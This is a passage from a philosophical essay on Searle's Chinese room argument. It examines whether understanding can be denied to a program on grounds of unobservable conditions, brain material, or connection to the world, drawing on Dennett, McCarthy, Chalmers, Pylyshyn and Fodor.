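The further condition in premise 4 might be that understanding requires conscious experience. A philosophical "zombie" is an imagined creature that looks and behaves just like a normal human but has no conscious experience. Under this condition, a zombie would not understand English, but nobody could tell it from a person who did. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this looks like a distinction without a difference. Robert Wright complains in his Nonzero essay that anyone who denies understanding to computers on this ground makes the denial "impervious to counterargument".

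In a stranger case from the Encyclopedia, someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you correctly answer 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question, and no listener would ever find out. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein think considerations like these show that the experience is irrelevant, since people teach one another language by responding to what learners say and do.

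However, a critic who moves from "nobody could find out" to "there is no difference" needs something like verificationism, the doctrine that a claim has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. This is a strong doctrine to accept. Suppose a merchant living before chemistry buys a lump of yellow metal that passes every test he knows. The metal either is or isn't gold, even if he can't tell which. Searle accused AI researchers of a related mistake, a "residual behaviorism or operationalism". Operationalism defines a thing by the procedure for testing it, as though being gold just meant passing the merchant's tests.

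The comparison with gold helps Searle only up to a point, because the difference the merchant missed could be detected. Chemists later found the hidden nature of gold, which explains its weight, its resistance to tarnish, and why an imitation would fail tests the merchant hadn't thought of. Gold is a natural kind, a class whose members share an underlying nature that people can discover and be wrong about. If understanding is a natural kind too, investigators might find that some machines belong to it. Ned Block suggested in his 1980 comment on Searle that people might have to change their concept of understanding to fit a reality in which certain robots and human beings are of one kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jerome Wakefield defended a similar objection in 2003. He held that a computational theory of meaning is a scientific theory, supported by what it explains, rather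 than an analysis of what people ordinarily have in mind, and that it may require people to revise their intuitions. So the natural-kind objection frees Searle from verificationism, but it leaves open whether the room understands.

Searle's exclusion of the room rests partly on something observable. The answers don't reveal how the room produces them, but anyone who opened the door would see a man matching shapes against a ledger. Functionalists also care about what goes on inside a system, and can agree with Searle that the Turing test is too narrowly focused on behaviour. The objection that a condition for understanding has no observable consequence is therefore serious if the condition would leave no trace in either a system's answers or its workings, but it fails against a condition about the workings. Defenders of such a condition still have to show that the observed difference has anything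 to do with understanding.

### Mere restatement

Defining understanding as whatever native speakers have and programs lack would exclude the room without giving a reason. One way to detect such a definition is to restate it without mentioning programs, computers or rooms, and then apply it to a case nobody had in mind when writing it.

Searle's phrase "causal powers" doesn't help decide which systems understand. In the abstract of his paper, Searle writes that any mechanism capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he calls this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it. But to find out whether silicon has the right powers, one would first have to know whether silicon can understand. The phrase may still be useful as a placeholder for something that neuroscience will one day specify, much as the merchant could have spoken of "whatever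 makes this gold", but until then it doesn't rule out any system.

He does better with his account of mental content. A belief has conditions of satisfaction, which are the conditions under which it would be true. The belief that the hamburger is burnt is true if the hamburger is burnt, and the desire for another hamburger is satisfied if another arrives. This content, not any particular shape, makes a belief the belief it is, since people can express one belief in indefinitely many sentences of different languages. Understanding the word "hamburger" would then mean having states with the right content when one reads or writes it. This account doesn't mention computers, and it gives sensible results in other cases. An actor who has learned a speech in Finnish by sound alone doesn't understand what he recites, though he is human and gets every word right.

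So Searle's definition does more than restate his conclusion, but it doesn't by itself rule out understanding in the Chinese room. It leaves open whether any state of the whole system has the content that a hamburger is burnt. Searle answers no by adding the thesis that handling symbols by their shape gives them no content. He can argue for that thesis, but if he built it into the definition, the definition would only restate his conclusion.

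### No explanatory or practical use

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that Searle's example reveals only how English speakers use "understand". They hesitate to apply it to cases that look very unlike the familiar ones, but Pinker thought this hesitation had no scientific importance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out an argument from evolution that strengthens this complaint. Natural selection works on what organisms do. In Searle's view, a system of water pipes and valves could in principle do everything that an understanding creature does without understanding anything. A creature that understands would then have no advantage over one that merely processes information, so selection could not favour understanding, and its existence would be a puzzle. Genuine understanding would be "epiphenomenal", meaning it would have no effects of its own. The Encyclopedia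 ends the discussion with an imaginary robot that accepts a philosopher's proof that it understands nothing, then asks to resume its conversation about unreliable narrators in Brontë.

But selection acts only on variants that arise, and early humans never competed with systems of water pipes that could hold a conversation. Similarly, selection would not favour a muscular heart over an electric pump that did the same job equally well. Muscular hearts evolved anyway, and the contraction of muscle explains how an animal's blood circulates. Understanding could likewise be how brains manage conversation, even if something else could manage it differently. Searle believes something close to this, since he describes human mental states as causing the behaviour that expresses them. The evolutionary argument damages only the view that understanding is an addition to brain processes that would produce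 all the same behaviour without it.

The comparison creates a problem for Searle. When surgeons replace a heart with a pump, they call the pump an artificial heart, and the Encyclopedia raises the question of whether this is a simulation of a heart or a working duplicate made of other materials. If understanding evolved because of what it does, then something else that does the same has at least a fair claim to be called understanding.

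People also distinguish between understanding and getting the answers right in everyday life. A teacher who judges that a pupil understands long division expects her to solve problems that weren't in the lesson. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to tap out the answers to sums with his hoof, but he was picking up unconscious cues from his trainer. Someone who knew this could predict when he would fail. Wright gives a more recent example of a language model that correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but then could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. A condition about how a system produces its answers can therefore be quite useful in practice, because nobody has tested real systems on everything.

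It loses that use in the Chinese room, where Searle stipulates that the answers will always be as good as a native speaker's. He meant this to make his conclusion as general as possible, but it also means that no one outside the room could ever benefit from knowing that the conclusion was true.

### A definition that includes everything

Searle thought his opponents' definition was the empty one. He argued that if a suitable input, a suitable output and a program in between are enough for cognition, then even the stomach would count as cognitive, because at some level of description it processes information and carries out any number of programs. One can object that the room takes in information while the stomach takes in food. Searle replied that neither the food nor the Chinese symbols contain information from the operator's point of view. The information in the symbols exists only for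 the programmers and the people outside, who could also treat the contents of a stomach as information if they liked.

Searle's other example came from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had written in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle asked his readers to take this seriously for a minute and consider whether the hunk of metal on the wall could have beliefs that were nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He thought the study of the mind starts from facts such as that human beings have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He also thought such a theory would be useless as a science of the mind, because if "now the mind is everywhere", the theory can't explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

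A definition under which everything understands does indeed distinguish nothing, so it is as empty as one that excludes things by decree. It is less clear that McCarthy's view has this defect. Searle quotes him as attributing beliefs to "most machines capable of problem solving performance", and then treats the remark as covering most of the machines in the room, including the telephone and the light switch. McCarthy protested in his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that he held no such pantheistic notion. He wrote that belief may usefully be ascribed only where ascribing it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system.

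McCarthy's 1979 paper gives the standard in more detail. An ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps people understand the machine, predict it or repair it. It must also distinguish the machine's present state from other states it might be in, or from the states of other machines. McCarthy then lists what makes one set of ascribed beliefs better than another. The beliefs should include some of their own obvious consequences, change reasonably as observations come in, be as consistent as possible, and make the machine's behaviour look fairly rational given its goals. Where two sets account for the behaviour equally well, the smaller is better, so a stone that never changes and does nothing gets no beliefs.

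By these rules, a simple thermostat gets three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy adds that it has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. He admits that people can understand thermostats well without any of this, and that he made the claim partly to provoke. In his reply to Searle, he compares including such a simple case to counting 0 and 1 as numbers. Nobody would need a number system just for them, but a system that left them out would be awkward.

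The vocabulary of belief becomes more useful as machines get more complicated. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Talk of beliefs helped him list the possible faults before he knew anything about the wiring. Supposing that a stomach believes food has arrived doesn't help anyone predict digestion. Searle said there was no principled way to distinguish the stomach from the Chinese-speaking system, and this difference in usefulness gives McCarthy one.

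### Beliefs that earn their keep

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned a similar standard into a definition of belief. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. One can take the physical stance and work from its material and the laws of physics. One can take the design stance, ignoring the material and assuming that the thing will do what it was designed to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. Or one can take the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. For Dennett, to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance.

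Dennett then asked whether the definition excludes anything. The lectern he was speaking from could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett ruled it out because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs they attributed to it to fit, so the method added no predictive power. He allowed that the method works a little even for clams, for apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and for lightning. His definition is therefore one of degree, but it still excludes some things.

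Searle had insisted that the line between the mental and the non-mental must not depend on the observer, or people would be free to treat hurricanes as having minds and each other as having none. Dennett answers that anyone may adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but whether it works is an objective fact. To defend this, he imagines Martians so good at physics that they predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They foresee exactly how a stockbroker's finger will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares. But if that is all they see, they miss that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. That pattern is real, and only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can describe it.

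The Martians are also a problem for Searle's reason for denying the robot intentionality. Searle wrote that if people could account for the robot's behaviour without assuming that it had mental states, they would not attribute intentionality to it, "especially if we knew it had a formal program". But the Martians can account for all human behaviour without that assumption, and Searle doesn't want them to conclude that people understand nothing. So a lower-level explanation can't by itself disqualify a system. McCarthy makes the same point about programs. Even someone with a complete listing may be unable to observe a program's current state, may find simulating it a billion times too slow, and may want generalizations that no number of simulations would supply. Searle therefore has to rely on the robot's having a formal program, and so once again on the thesis that a formal program cannot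 have content.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter test called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers just that range of behaviour. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get some shows a unity that a description of the mechanisms would miss. An ordinary thermostat does badly on this test, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. McCarthy could answer that different thermostats work by different mechanisms and share only the beliefs, though this unity is weaker than an animal's.

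The Chinese room does well by all these standards. Anyone who has read the story can predict that the room will answer "No" when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, by supposing that it understood what happened. Most people could not work out that answer from the ledger. The same supposition also lets them predict the room's answers to thousands of differently worded questions that send the operator to different pages.

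Even so, this reasoning supports a weaker conclusion about the room than the central argument's. McCarthy saw no need to say that a thermostat which believes the room is too cold understands the *concept* "too cold". Dennett thought that a thermostat's link to the world was too poor to give its states much meaning, since the same device could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He argued that as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer interpretations fit it, until in practice only one is left. The text-only room has an enormous number of internal connections, but its only link to the world is the slot. By the standards of Searle's critics, then, the room may have states worth calling beliefs about the story before it fully understands "hamburger".

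Searle would also reject the step from "it is useful to treat the room as understanding" to "the room understands". To him that would be one more metaphor, like saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Dennett holds that being a believer consists in nothing more than being successfully treated as one. They disagree about what belief is, and neither position is empty. Anyone who thinks pure imitation could make a system predictable in this way would find Dennett's position hard to accept, while Searle must explain what the imitation lacks.

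### What is left of the argument

Premise 1 holds as long as it demands the same criterion for everyone, and not the same verdict whenever the answers match. Premise 6 also holds, because a condition that makes no difference gives nobody a reason to exclude anything. Premise 3 holds for written conversation but fails in the case of the tray of food. Premise 2 is acceptable as a list of evidence but begs the question as a definition of understanding.

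Premise 5 is false as a general claim, because some conditions that would exclude the room are observable, can be stated without naming the room, and help predict how real systems behave. So it doesn't follow that every fair definition must include the whole system. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that anyone who excludes the system must give a condition that can be checked without already knowing whether the system understands. They must also give a reason to think that the condition bears on understanding and not merely on how the system happens to work. Whether the system runs a program is easy to check, but Searle's only reason to think this bears on understanding is still his thesis that symbols handled by shape have no content.

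## Whether exclusion comes down to physical material

Many of Searle's critics suspect that his thesis about symbols disguises a simpler preference for brain tissue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they call this fault "substance chauvinism". In the 1980s, R. Sharvy attacked Searle in "It Ain't the Meat, It's the Motion", and J. Maloney defended him in "The Right Stuff".

### What Searle claimed about brains

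Searle held that brains cause understanding. He thought he understood English because he was an organism with a certain chemical and physical structure, which under the right conditions can produce perception, learning and understanding. He never claimed that only this structure could do so. Martians might understand things with brains made of different stuff, and he called this an empirical question, like whether something chemically different from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, likewise said that nobody yet knew whether a thinking machine could be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

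The charge of chauvinism therefore doesn't apply to Searle's main thesis, that no program is enough by itself for understanding, whatever it runs on, including a human brain. The operator is made of the right material, but memorizing the program still doesn't teach him Chinese.

Another passage in the 1980 paper is harder to defend. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle dismissed both materials, along with wind and plumbing, as "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality. But if we have to investigate Martians to find out whether they have intentionality, we should have to investigate water pipes too, and Searle didn't mention any such investigation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Steven Pinker recalls a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think,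 because human heads are full of meat.

Searle thought his opponents were the prejudiced ones. He argued that if the mind is a program, and a program is independent of the hardware that runs it, then nothing specifically mental has any essential connection with the brain. He called this a residual form of dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate. He was surprised by how many AI researchers were shocked at the idea that mental phenomena might depend on the brain's chemistry. A functionalist can answer that people make clocks out of brass, quartz or dripping water, and nobody infers that timekeeping happens outside the physical world. Still, the claim that the material makes no difference is a claim about the world, and it needs as much support as its denial.

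### What to measure in a Martian

Searle's comparison with photosynthesis ought to make his position testable. Plants use light to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar and oxygen. Someone who doubted that chlorophyll was necessary could shine a light on a different substance, supply water and carbon dioxide, and test for sugar and oxygen. This works because the test doesn't depend on what the substance is. The same is true of lactation, another of Searle's examples, since a chemist can analyse a white liquid without knowing where it came from.

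It is much less clear what one would measure in a Martian. Good answers in Chinese wouldn't be enough, because Searle says a system that understands nothing can give them. Nor would internal processes that keep track of who ordered the hamburger and whether he paid, because he thinks a program can imitate those too. For Searle the product is the meaning itself, the fact that some state of the Martian is about hamburgers, and nobody has a way of detecting it that both sides accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn complained that Searle treated intentionality as a stuff "secreted by the brain". This is a little unfair, because Searle brought in milk and sugar to show that simulating a process doesn't yield its product, and that point doesn't require meaning to be a substance. But he still treats whether the Martian understands as an empirical question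 without having a measurement that could answer it.

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, challenged Searle on this with a thought experiment in which surgeons open your head and find silicon chips. According to Searle, you would learn that silicon can produce understanding, because you know that you understand things, but nobody else would learn this. If the surgeons found chips in a third person's head, that person's perfectly normal behaviour would not be evidence either way. Dennett wondered how Searle could then know that all organic brains produce understanding. The brains of left-handed people might only imitate it, and asking them wouldn't help, since they would say the same thing in either case.

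In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle replied that Dennett had misdescribed his argument as being about consciousness, when it was about meaning, and had assumed that whatever behaves as if it had mental states must have them. Neither reply supplies the missing measurement. By "behaviour" Dennett meant anything that outside observers could detect, including what goes on in a creature's gut or its RNA, so any such evidence would have met his request.

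Searle had accepted behaviour together with a similar body as public evidence that dogs have mental states, and the same evidence is available for left-handed people. For the Martians there is only the behaviour, because they act as if they understand but are made of something else.

### A brain made of water pipes

Searle came up with the water pipes in answer to a proposal for a program that would simulate every firing at every synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. He found the proposal odd coming from AI researchers, since strong AI was supposed to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined giving the operator a set of pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse. When Chinese symbols arrive, the operator looks up which valves to open and close, and once he has done so, a Chinese answer comes out at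 the far end.

Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He answered the suggestion that the two together understand it by saying that the man could do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. He concluded that the simulation copies the order of the firings but not their power to produce mental states, which is what matters about them.

This case depends on the direct impression that plumbing doesn't understand anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, it no longer depends on the operator's ignorance of Chinese, since he only helps the pipes work. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) relied on the same impression to argue that no machine could think. He wrote that if a thinking machine were enlarged until one could walk around in it as in a mill, one would find only parts pushing against one another. Searle can't draw that conclusion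 from the impression, because he is certain that brains understand, and a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only cells squirting chemicals. So the example shows that someone can imagine the right sequence of events without seeing any understanding in it, which is equally true of a brain. To conclude from this that the pipes don't understand, one has to assume that they lack something a brain has.

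Having the man imagine the pipes doesn't help Searle, because of what Copeland calls the simulation fallacy. Searle himself insists that if X simulates Y and Y understands, it doesn't follow that X understands. But then, as Copeland observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, if X simulates Y and X doesn't understand, it doesn't follow that Y doesn't understand either, since the two inferences are logically equivalent. So the man's failure to understand what he is simulating doesn't show whether the pipes, or a brain, understand.

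A functionalist can also object that the right sequence of events was never supposed to be enough for understanding. *Minds and Material Composition* describes a "de-integrated brain", made of real neurons that no longer affect one another. A controller sends each neuron a signal at the right moment, so that they fire in exactly the usual pattern. If these neurons understand nothing, then Searle is right that the pattern of firing isn't enough, but being made of neurons isn't enough either. The de-integrated brain lacks the usual functional organization, the way each part's activity depends on the activity of others, and functionalists say that this is what matters.

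### Neurons replaced one at a time

Pylyshyn's thought experiment instead keeps the organization and removes the material. Surgeons gradually replace the cells of your brain with chips, each of which responds to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. You would keep talking as you do now. But in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Pylyshyn wrote that on Searle's view "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". The circuits would cause you to make noises that other people took for words. Pylyshyn thought this was a good reason to reject Searle's view.

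In the Stanford Encyclopedia's own version, a disease is destroying the patient's neurons, and surgeons install artificial ones that Searle controls by radio from the Chinese room. When a light comes on, Searle works some switches as his program directs, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals at the right time. As the disease spreads, he takes over more and more cells. Nobody else will notice any difference. The question is whether the patient will, and if so, when and why.

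Suppose the patient is the diner in Searle's story, and all his neurons are replaced one by one between his ordering a hamburger and his complaining that it is burnt. If he no longer means anything by "burnt", then either the word lost its meaning for him when one particular neuron was replaced, or there was a period when he only partly meant it. In either case, he would have said throughout that he meant what he was saying.

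The philosopher David Chalmers used cases like this in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), chiefly to discuss conscious experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued that if one system could be turned into another, either gradually or by switching back and forth between flesh and silicon, then it is unlikely that only one of them has a given basic mental property. Gradual change proves little by itself, since wine can be turned into water a drop at a time. Switching is harder to dismiss because a man who switched between neurons and chips mid-sentence would finish it in the same way and, if asked, would deny that anything had happened, whereas anyone can taste the difference between wine and water.

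These cases show that if the material matters in its own right, meaning could come and go without affecting what anyone says, including the person who gains or loses it. They don't show that this is impossible. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Searle distinguishes the brain's power to produce mental states from its power to produce the right outputs for its inputs, and says that a successful robot "might be a total zombie". If a system can have the second power without the first, meaning could disappear without anyone noticing.

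The cases also assume that a chip could do everything a neuron does for its neighbours, but whether it could is a question of fact. Pylyshyn attributes to Searle a firmer view about chips than Searle held. If chips turned out to have the causal powers of neurons, Searle would agree that the diner still means what he says. But Searle could not tell from the operation, or from the diner's behaviour afterwards, whether they had those powers.

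### Storms, hearts and cakes

Searle argued that a computer simulation of understanding doesn't understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. In his view, people who think such a simulation understands are confusing simulating a thing with duplicating it.

But some simulations produce the real thing. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) mentions that he is typing on a machine that simulates an old-fashioned typewriter. He uses the example to argue that nobody would explain how typewriters work by saying that they run word-processing programs, but the words he typed were real. The Stanford Encyclopedia includes the question of whether people with artificial legs walk or only simulate walking, and it is hard to see why anyone would say they only simulate it.

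Chalmers proposed a principle for telling these cases apart. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, his principle is that a simulation of X is itself an X when being an X is an "organizational invariant", a property that depends only on a system's functional organization. To apply it, one imagines changing what the parts are made of while keeping the pattern of causes and effects among them, then asks whether the result is still an X.

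| X | What happens when only the organization is kept | Is a simulation of X an X? |
|---|---|---|
| A rainstorm | Nothing gets wet | No |
| Lactation | There is no milk | No |
| A heart | A metal pump can move blood, but a program on a laptop can't | Only if it is connected to blood vessels |
| A clock | It still tells the time | Yes, if it runs at the right rate |
| Understanding | This is what the two sides disagree about | Disputed |

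The principle shows that calling something "only a simulation" doesn't settle whether it has a property unless we know what kind of property it is. Searle's examples of simulated storms and fires persuade only someone who already thinks that understanding is more like wetness, which depends on the material, than like telling the time, which doesn't. Chalmers thinks that mental properties depend on organization alone, but the principle doesn't show this, and he needs the replacement cases to support it. Artificial hearts can't decide the matter either, because everyone agrees on what a heart is for and anyone can check whether the blood is moving, and neither is true of understanding.

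Chalmers also parodied a later version of Searle's argument, published in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Searle argued that programs are purely formal (syntactic), human minds have mental contents (semantics), and syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics, so programs by themselves are not sufficient for minds. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

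The parody's argument must be faulty, since people do make cakes by carrying out recipes. A recipe is only a string of words, but baking is a physical process with effects that no string of words has. Similarly, a program on a shelf can't do anything, but a computer running it is a physical system in which voltages cause other voltages. The parody defeats any argument that infers what a machine can't do while running a program from what the program is on paper.

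But the cake also suggests an answer for Searle. A recipe lists ingredients, and a cook who used sand instead of flour would not get a cake, whereas a program lists no ingredients. Searle argued in 1980 that whatever other causal properties a machine has when it runs a program, the same program can run on another machine that lacks them. The program therefore guarantees only that each stage brings about the next. This is correct, and it narrows the dispute to whether bringing about the right next stage each time could be enough for a mind. Dennett thinks that arranging how an object moves from state to state is "precisely what could give something a mind". Searle thinks a mind also needs other causal properties, which a program does not guarantee.

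### Speed

Dennett agrees that what a system is made of may matter, but only because the material affects what the system can do. A creature that can't work out what is going on around it in time to act is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. Dennett compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast machine could guide a body through the world, so he is willing to call it a mind but not the slow one. The speed that matters is relative to the surroundings, so the beer cans would do just as well if everything else slowed down by the same factor.

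Dennett then argued that perhaps only organic brains are fast enough. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had put the brain's average rate at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about a hundred thousand times faster than the parallel computers of the time. Supercomputers passed that figure long ago. But Dennett also suggested that each neuron might use the molecules inside it as tiny computers, in which case a chip simulating the neuron might never keep up. Another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, told him that a neuron could not exploit its molecules' speed, because the effects of single molecules spread through the cell too slowly. Dennett admitted that this argument was "very likely forlorn", but he was still willing to bet that anything as clever in real time as the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO would have an organic brain controlling it.

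Finding out what controlled the robot would settle that bet, but Searle's question about the Martians can't be settled this way. Speed is a physical condition that anyone can check, and Dennett explains what it is for. A speed requirement would exclude a Chinese room run by a real person, who might take years to answer the question about the hamburger. Searle avoids this difficulty by stipulating that the operator becomes very quick.

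Speed is less convincing as a condition for understanding, however. The philosopher Tim Maudlin denied that slowness violates any necessary condition of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Someone who takes a week to read a letter may still understand every word of it. The beer cans would be too slow to cross a road safely, but that is no reason to deny that they understand a story.

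Pinker argues that readers might misjudge the room because it runs so slowly. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had imagined someone who waves a magnet, sees no light, and decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Pinker says the waves are merely too slow to see, and that Searle has likewise slowed computation down until people no longer recognise it as understanding. If the room does understand, this would explain why it seems not to. But nobody has independent evidence about whether it understands, as physicists had about what light is.

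Searle thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain's operations. Copeland replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, that the brain may perform some basic operations, perhaps including genuine randomness, that no one could carry out by hand as a clerical routine. If so, the operator in the Chinese room could not reproduce what a brain does, and his failure to understand Chinese would be no objection to a functionalist who thinks those operations matter. A machine made of something else might also perform them, so this possibility doesn't favour one material.

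### The wall that runs a word processor

Searle's Chinese room was meant to show that symbols don't acquire meaning from the rules for handling them. In his 1990 address he gave a new argument, that nothing is a symbol unless someone treats it as one. The 0s and 1s in a home computer are voltages or other physical things that engineers have agreed to count as 0s and 1s. Almost anything else could be used instead. Ned Block had described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and Pylyshyn had suggested a group of trained pigeons. Searle contrasted this with a carburettor, which can't be made out of pigeons because it has to have a particular physical effect.

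If a thing is a computer whenever someone could assign 0s and 1s to it, then everything is a computer. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. This would be a serious problem for functionalists who identify understanding with running the right program, because observers would decide which program someone is running but not whether he understands Chinese.

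Block, Chalmers and others answered that a program specifies what a system would do with other inputs as well as what it does with the input it receives. For example, a very small program might answer "No" to a story about a burnt hamburger and "Yes" to one about a delicious hamburger. Someone feeds in the burnt version, and an observer labels the state of the wall at that moment "has read the burnt story" and its state a minute later "answers No". The wall then seems to have run the program. But if the other story had come in, the wall's molecules would have moved the same way and it would still have ended in the state labeled "answers No", whereas a system that really runs the program would have answered "Yes".

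According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Haugeland added that a system with real symbols must be able to write them and read them back reliably, and that no pattern picked out of a wall can do this. Georges Rey pointed out that a property can be missing from physics textbooks without depending on observers.

Searle had partly anticipated this reply. He conceded that a stricter definition of computation, one that included the causal relations among a program's states, would probably solve the problem of the wall. But he thought the deeper problem would remain, because someone still has to assign those states a computational role. People might find chair-shaped objects in nature, he wrote, but an object functions as a chair only if somebody uses it or regards it as one.

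But observers choose less than this comparison suggests. In one of Block's examples the two voltage levels are 4 and 7 volts, and engineers can decide which to call 1, but not whether a change in one voltage would cause a change in another. Functionalists can give up the labels and rely on these dependencies, which exist whether or not anyone has described them.

Searle's new argument also creates a problem for his old one. In 1980 he wrote that people would stop crediting the humanlike robot with a mind once they learned that it ran a formal program. But if everything runs programs, that fact doesn't distinguish the robot from them. Searle can still maintain that no program is *sufficient* for understanding, but he can't exclude the robot for running one. He would have to say what the robot lacks, and his answer would have to be the causal powers of a brain.

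### A hypothesis without a test

The claim that understanding depends on a particular material could mean that only some materials can support the organization that understanding requires, and run it fast enough. Dennett's speculation about neurons was of this kind, and engineers can test it by trying to build the same organization out of something else. The claim could also mean that the material matters even when the organization is the same. Two systems might then match in every cause and effect among their parts, although only one of them understood. Searle needs this stronger claim to say that a perfect silicon copy of a brain might understand nothing.

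Brain research has trouble showing whether understanding depends on the brain's material or its organization, because in human beings the two always come together. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions studies of anaesthesia suggesting that people lose consciousness when connections and the flow of information in the cortex are disrupted. It comments that such an abstract basis for consciousness would favour functionalists, while a basis inside the cells would favour Searle. But suppose researchers found a chemical without which people stopped understanding words. Understanding might need the chemical itself, or neurons might need it to affect one another properly. To find out, the researchers would have to remove the chemical while keeping each neuron's effects on the others exactly the same. Their subjects would then go on talking, and saying that they understood, just as before, so the researchers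 would see no sign of a loss even if there had been one.

Even so, the stronger claim, that understanding requires a particular material, isn't empty, because once someone names the material, anyone can check which systems contain it. The claim might also be true. But Searle never named the material. If he had, he would still have needed to identify a product of understanding that people could look for without first deciding who understands, as they can look for the sugar that photosynthesis produces. Until someone finds such a product, the presence or absence of a material is no reason to exclude a system.

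Functionalists can't test their view of the silicon copy either, since every undisputed case of understanding so far involves a brain. But they have one advantage, which is that the copy's organization would explain everything it said, including what it said about its own understanding, so the missing chemistry wouldn't be needed to explain any of it.

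## Exclusion by connection to the world, history or experience

Someone who can't say what is special about brain tissue can still give three possible reasons for denying that the Chinese room understands, whatever it is made of and however well it answers. The room has never encountered a hamburger, it has never learned by trial and error what one is, and it may have no conscious experience when it reads the word. An ordinary Chinese speaker has the contact, the history of learning and the experience together, so philosophers have had to invent cases that separate them.

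### The robot reply

AI researchers at Yale suggested to Searle that he put the computer inside a robot. A television camera would let the robot see, and its program would make it walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. Their argument, known as the robot reply, was that this machine would really understand, unlike Schank's story program. The suggestion is natural because most people learn what a hamburger is by seeing or tasting one, or by hearing how it relates to things they already know.

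Searle answered that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" his point, because if a machine needs causal relations with the outside world to understand, then cognition isn't only a matter of handling symbols. He was right that the reply abandons strong AI as he defined it, since the right program is no longer enough for understanding. But the reply still implies that a machine controlled by a program could understand, and Searle rejected that too.

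Searle imagined putting the operator inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the operator receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors in its arms and legs. He doesn't know this and follows his rules as before. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and simply moves about as a result of its wiring and program.

The operator's ignorance is no better evidence about the robot than it was about the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it answers "My old friend Shakey" (Shakey was an early mobile robot). Searle, telephoned inside the robot, complains in English about the same four walls. He also would not be guilty of homicide if the robot rampaged through Tokyo.

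Searle's other argument is that the camera supplies only more symbols. In one version of the story, its output reaches the operator as a stream of digits on a ticker tape, which doesn't help him learn what any Chinese character means. But human eyes supply the brain only with nerve impulses, which don't resemble the things people see either. If people can understand anyway, Searle has to explain why a robot that receives digits can't, and appealing to the brain's unspecified causal powers doesn't explain it.

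### Fodor and the man in the middle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had helped develop the computational theory of mind, agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs. But he thought a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have beliefs about it, and that connections passing through a man in the robot's head were not the right ones. In his view, Searle had found one kind of connection that fails and wrongly concluded that every kind would. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were.

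He was right about the logic but conceded more than he had to. If the operator makes no mistakes, the robot's internal state for "hamburger" will occur when hamburgers are present as reliably as it would if a chip did his job. It's hard to see why having a person as one of the links should break the connection.

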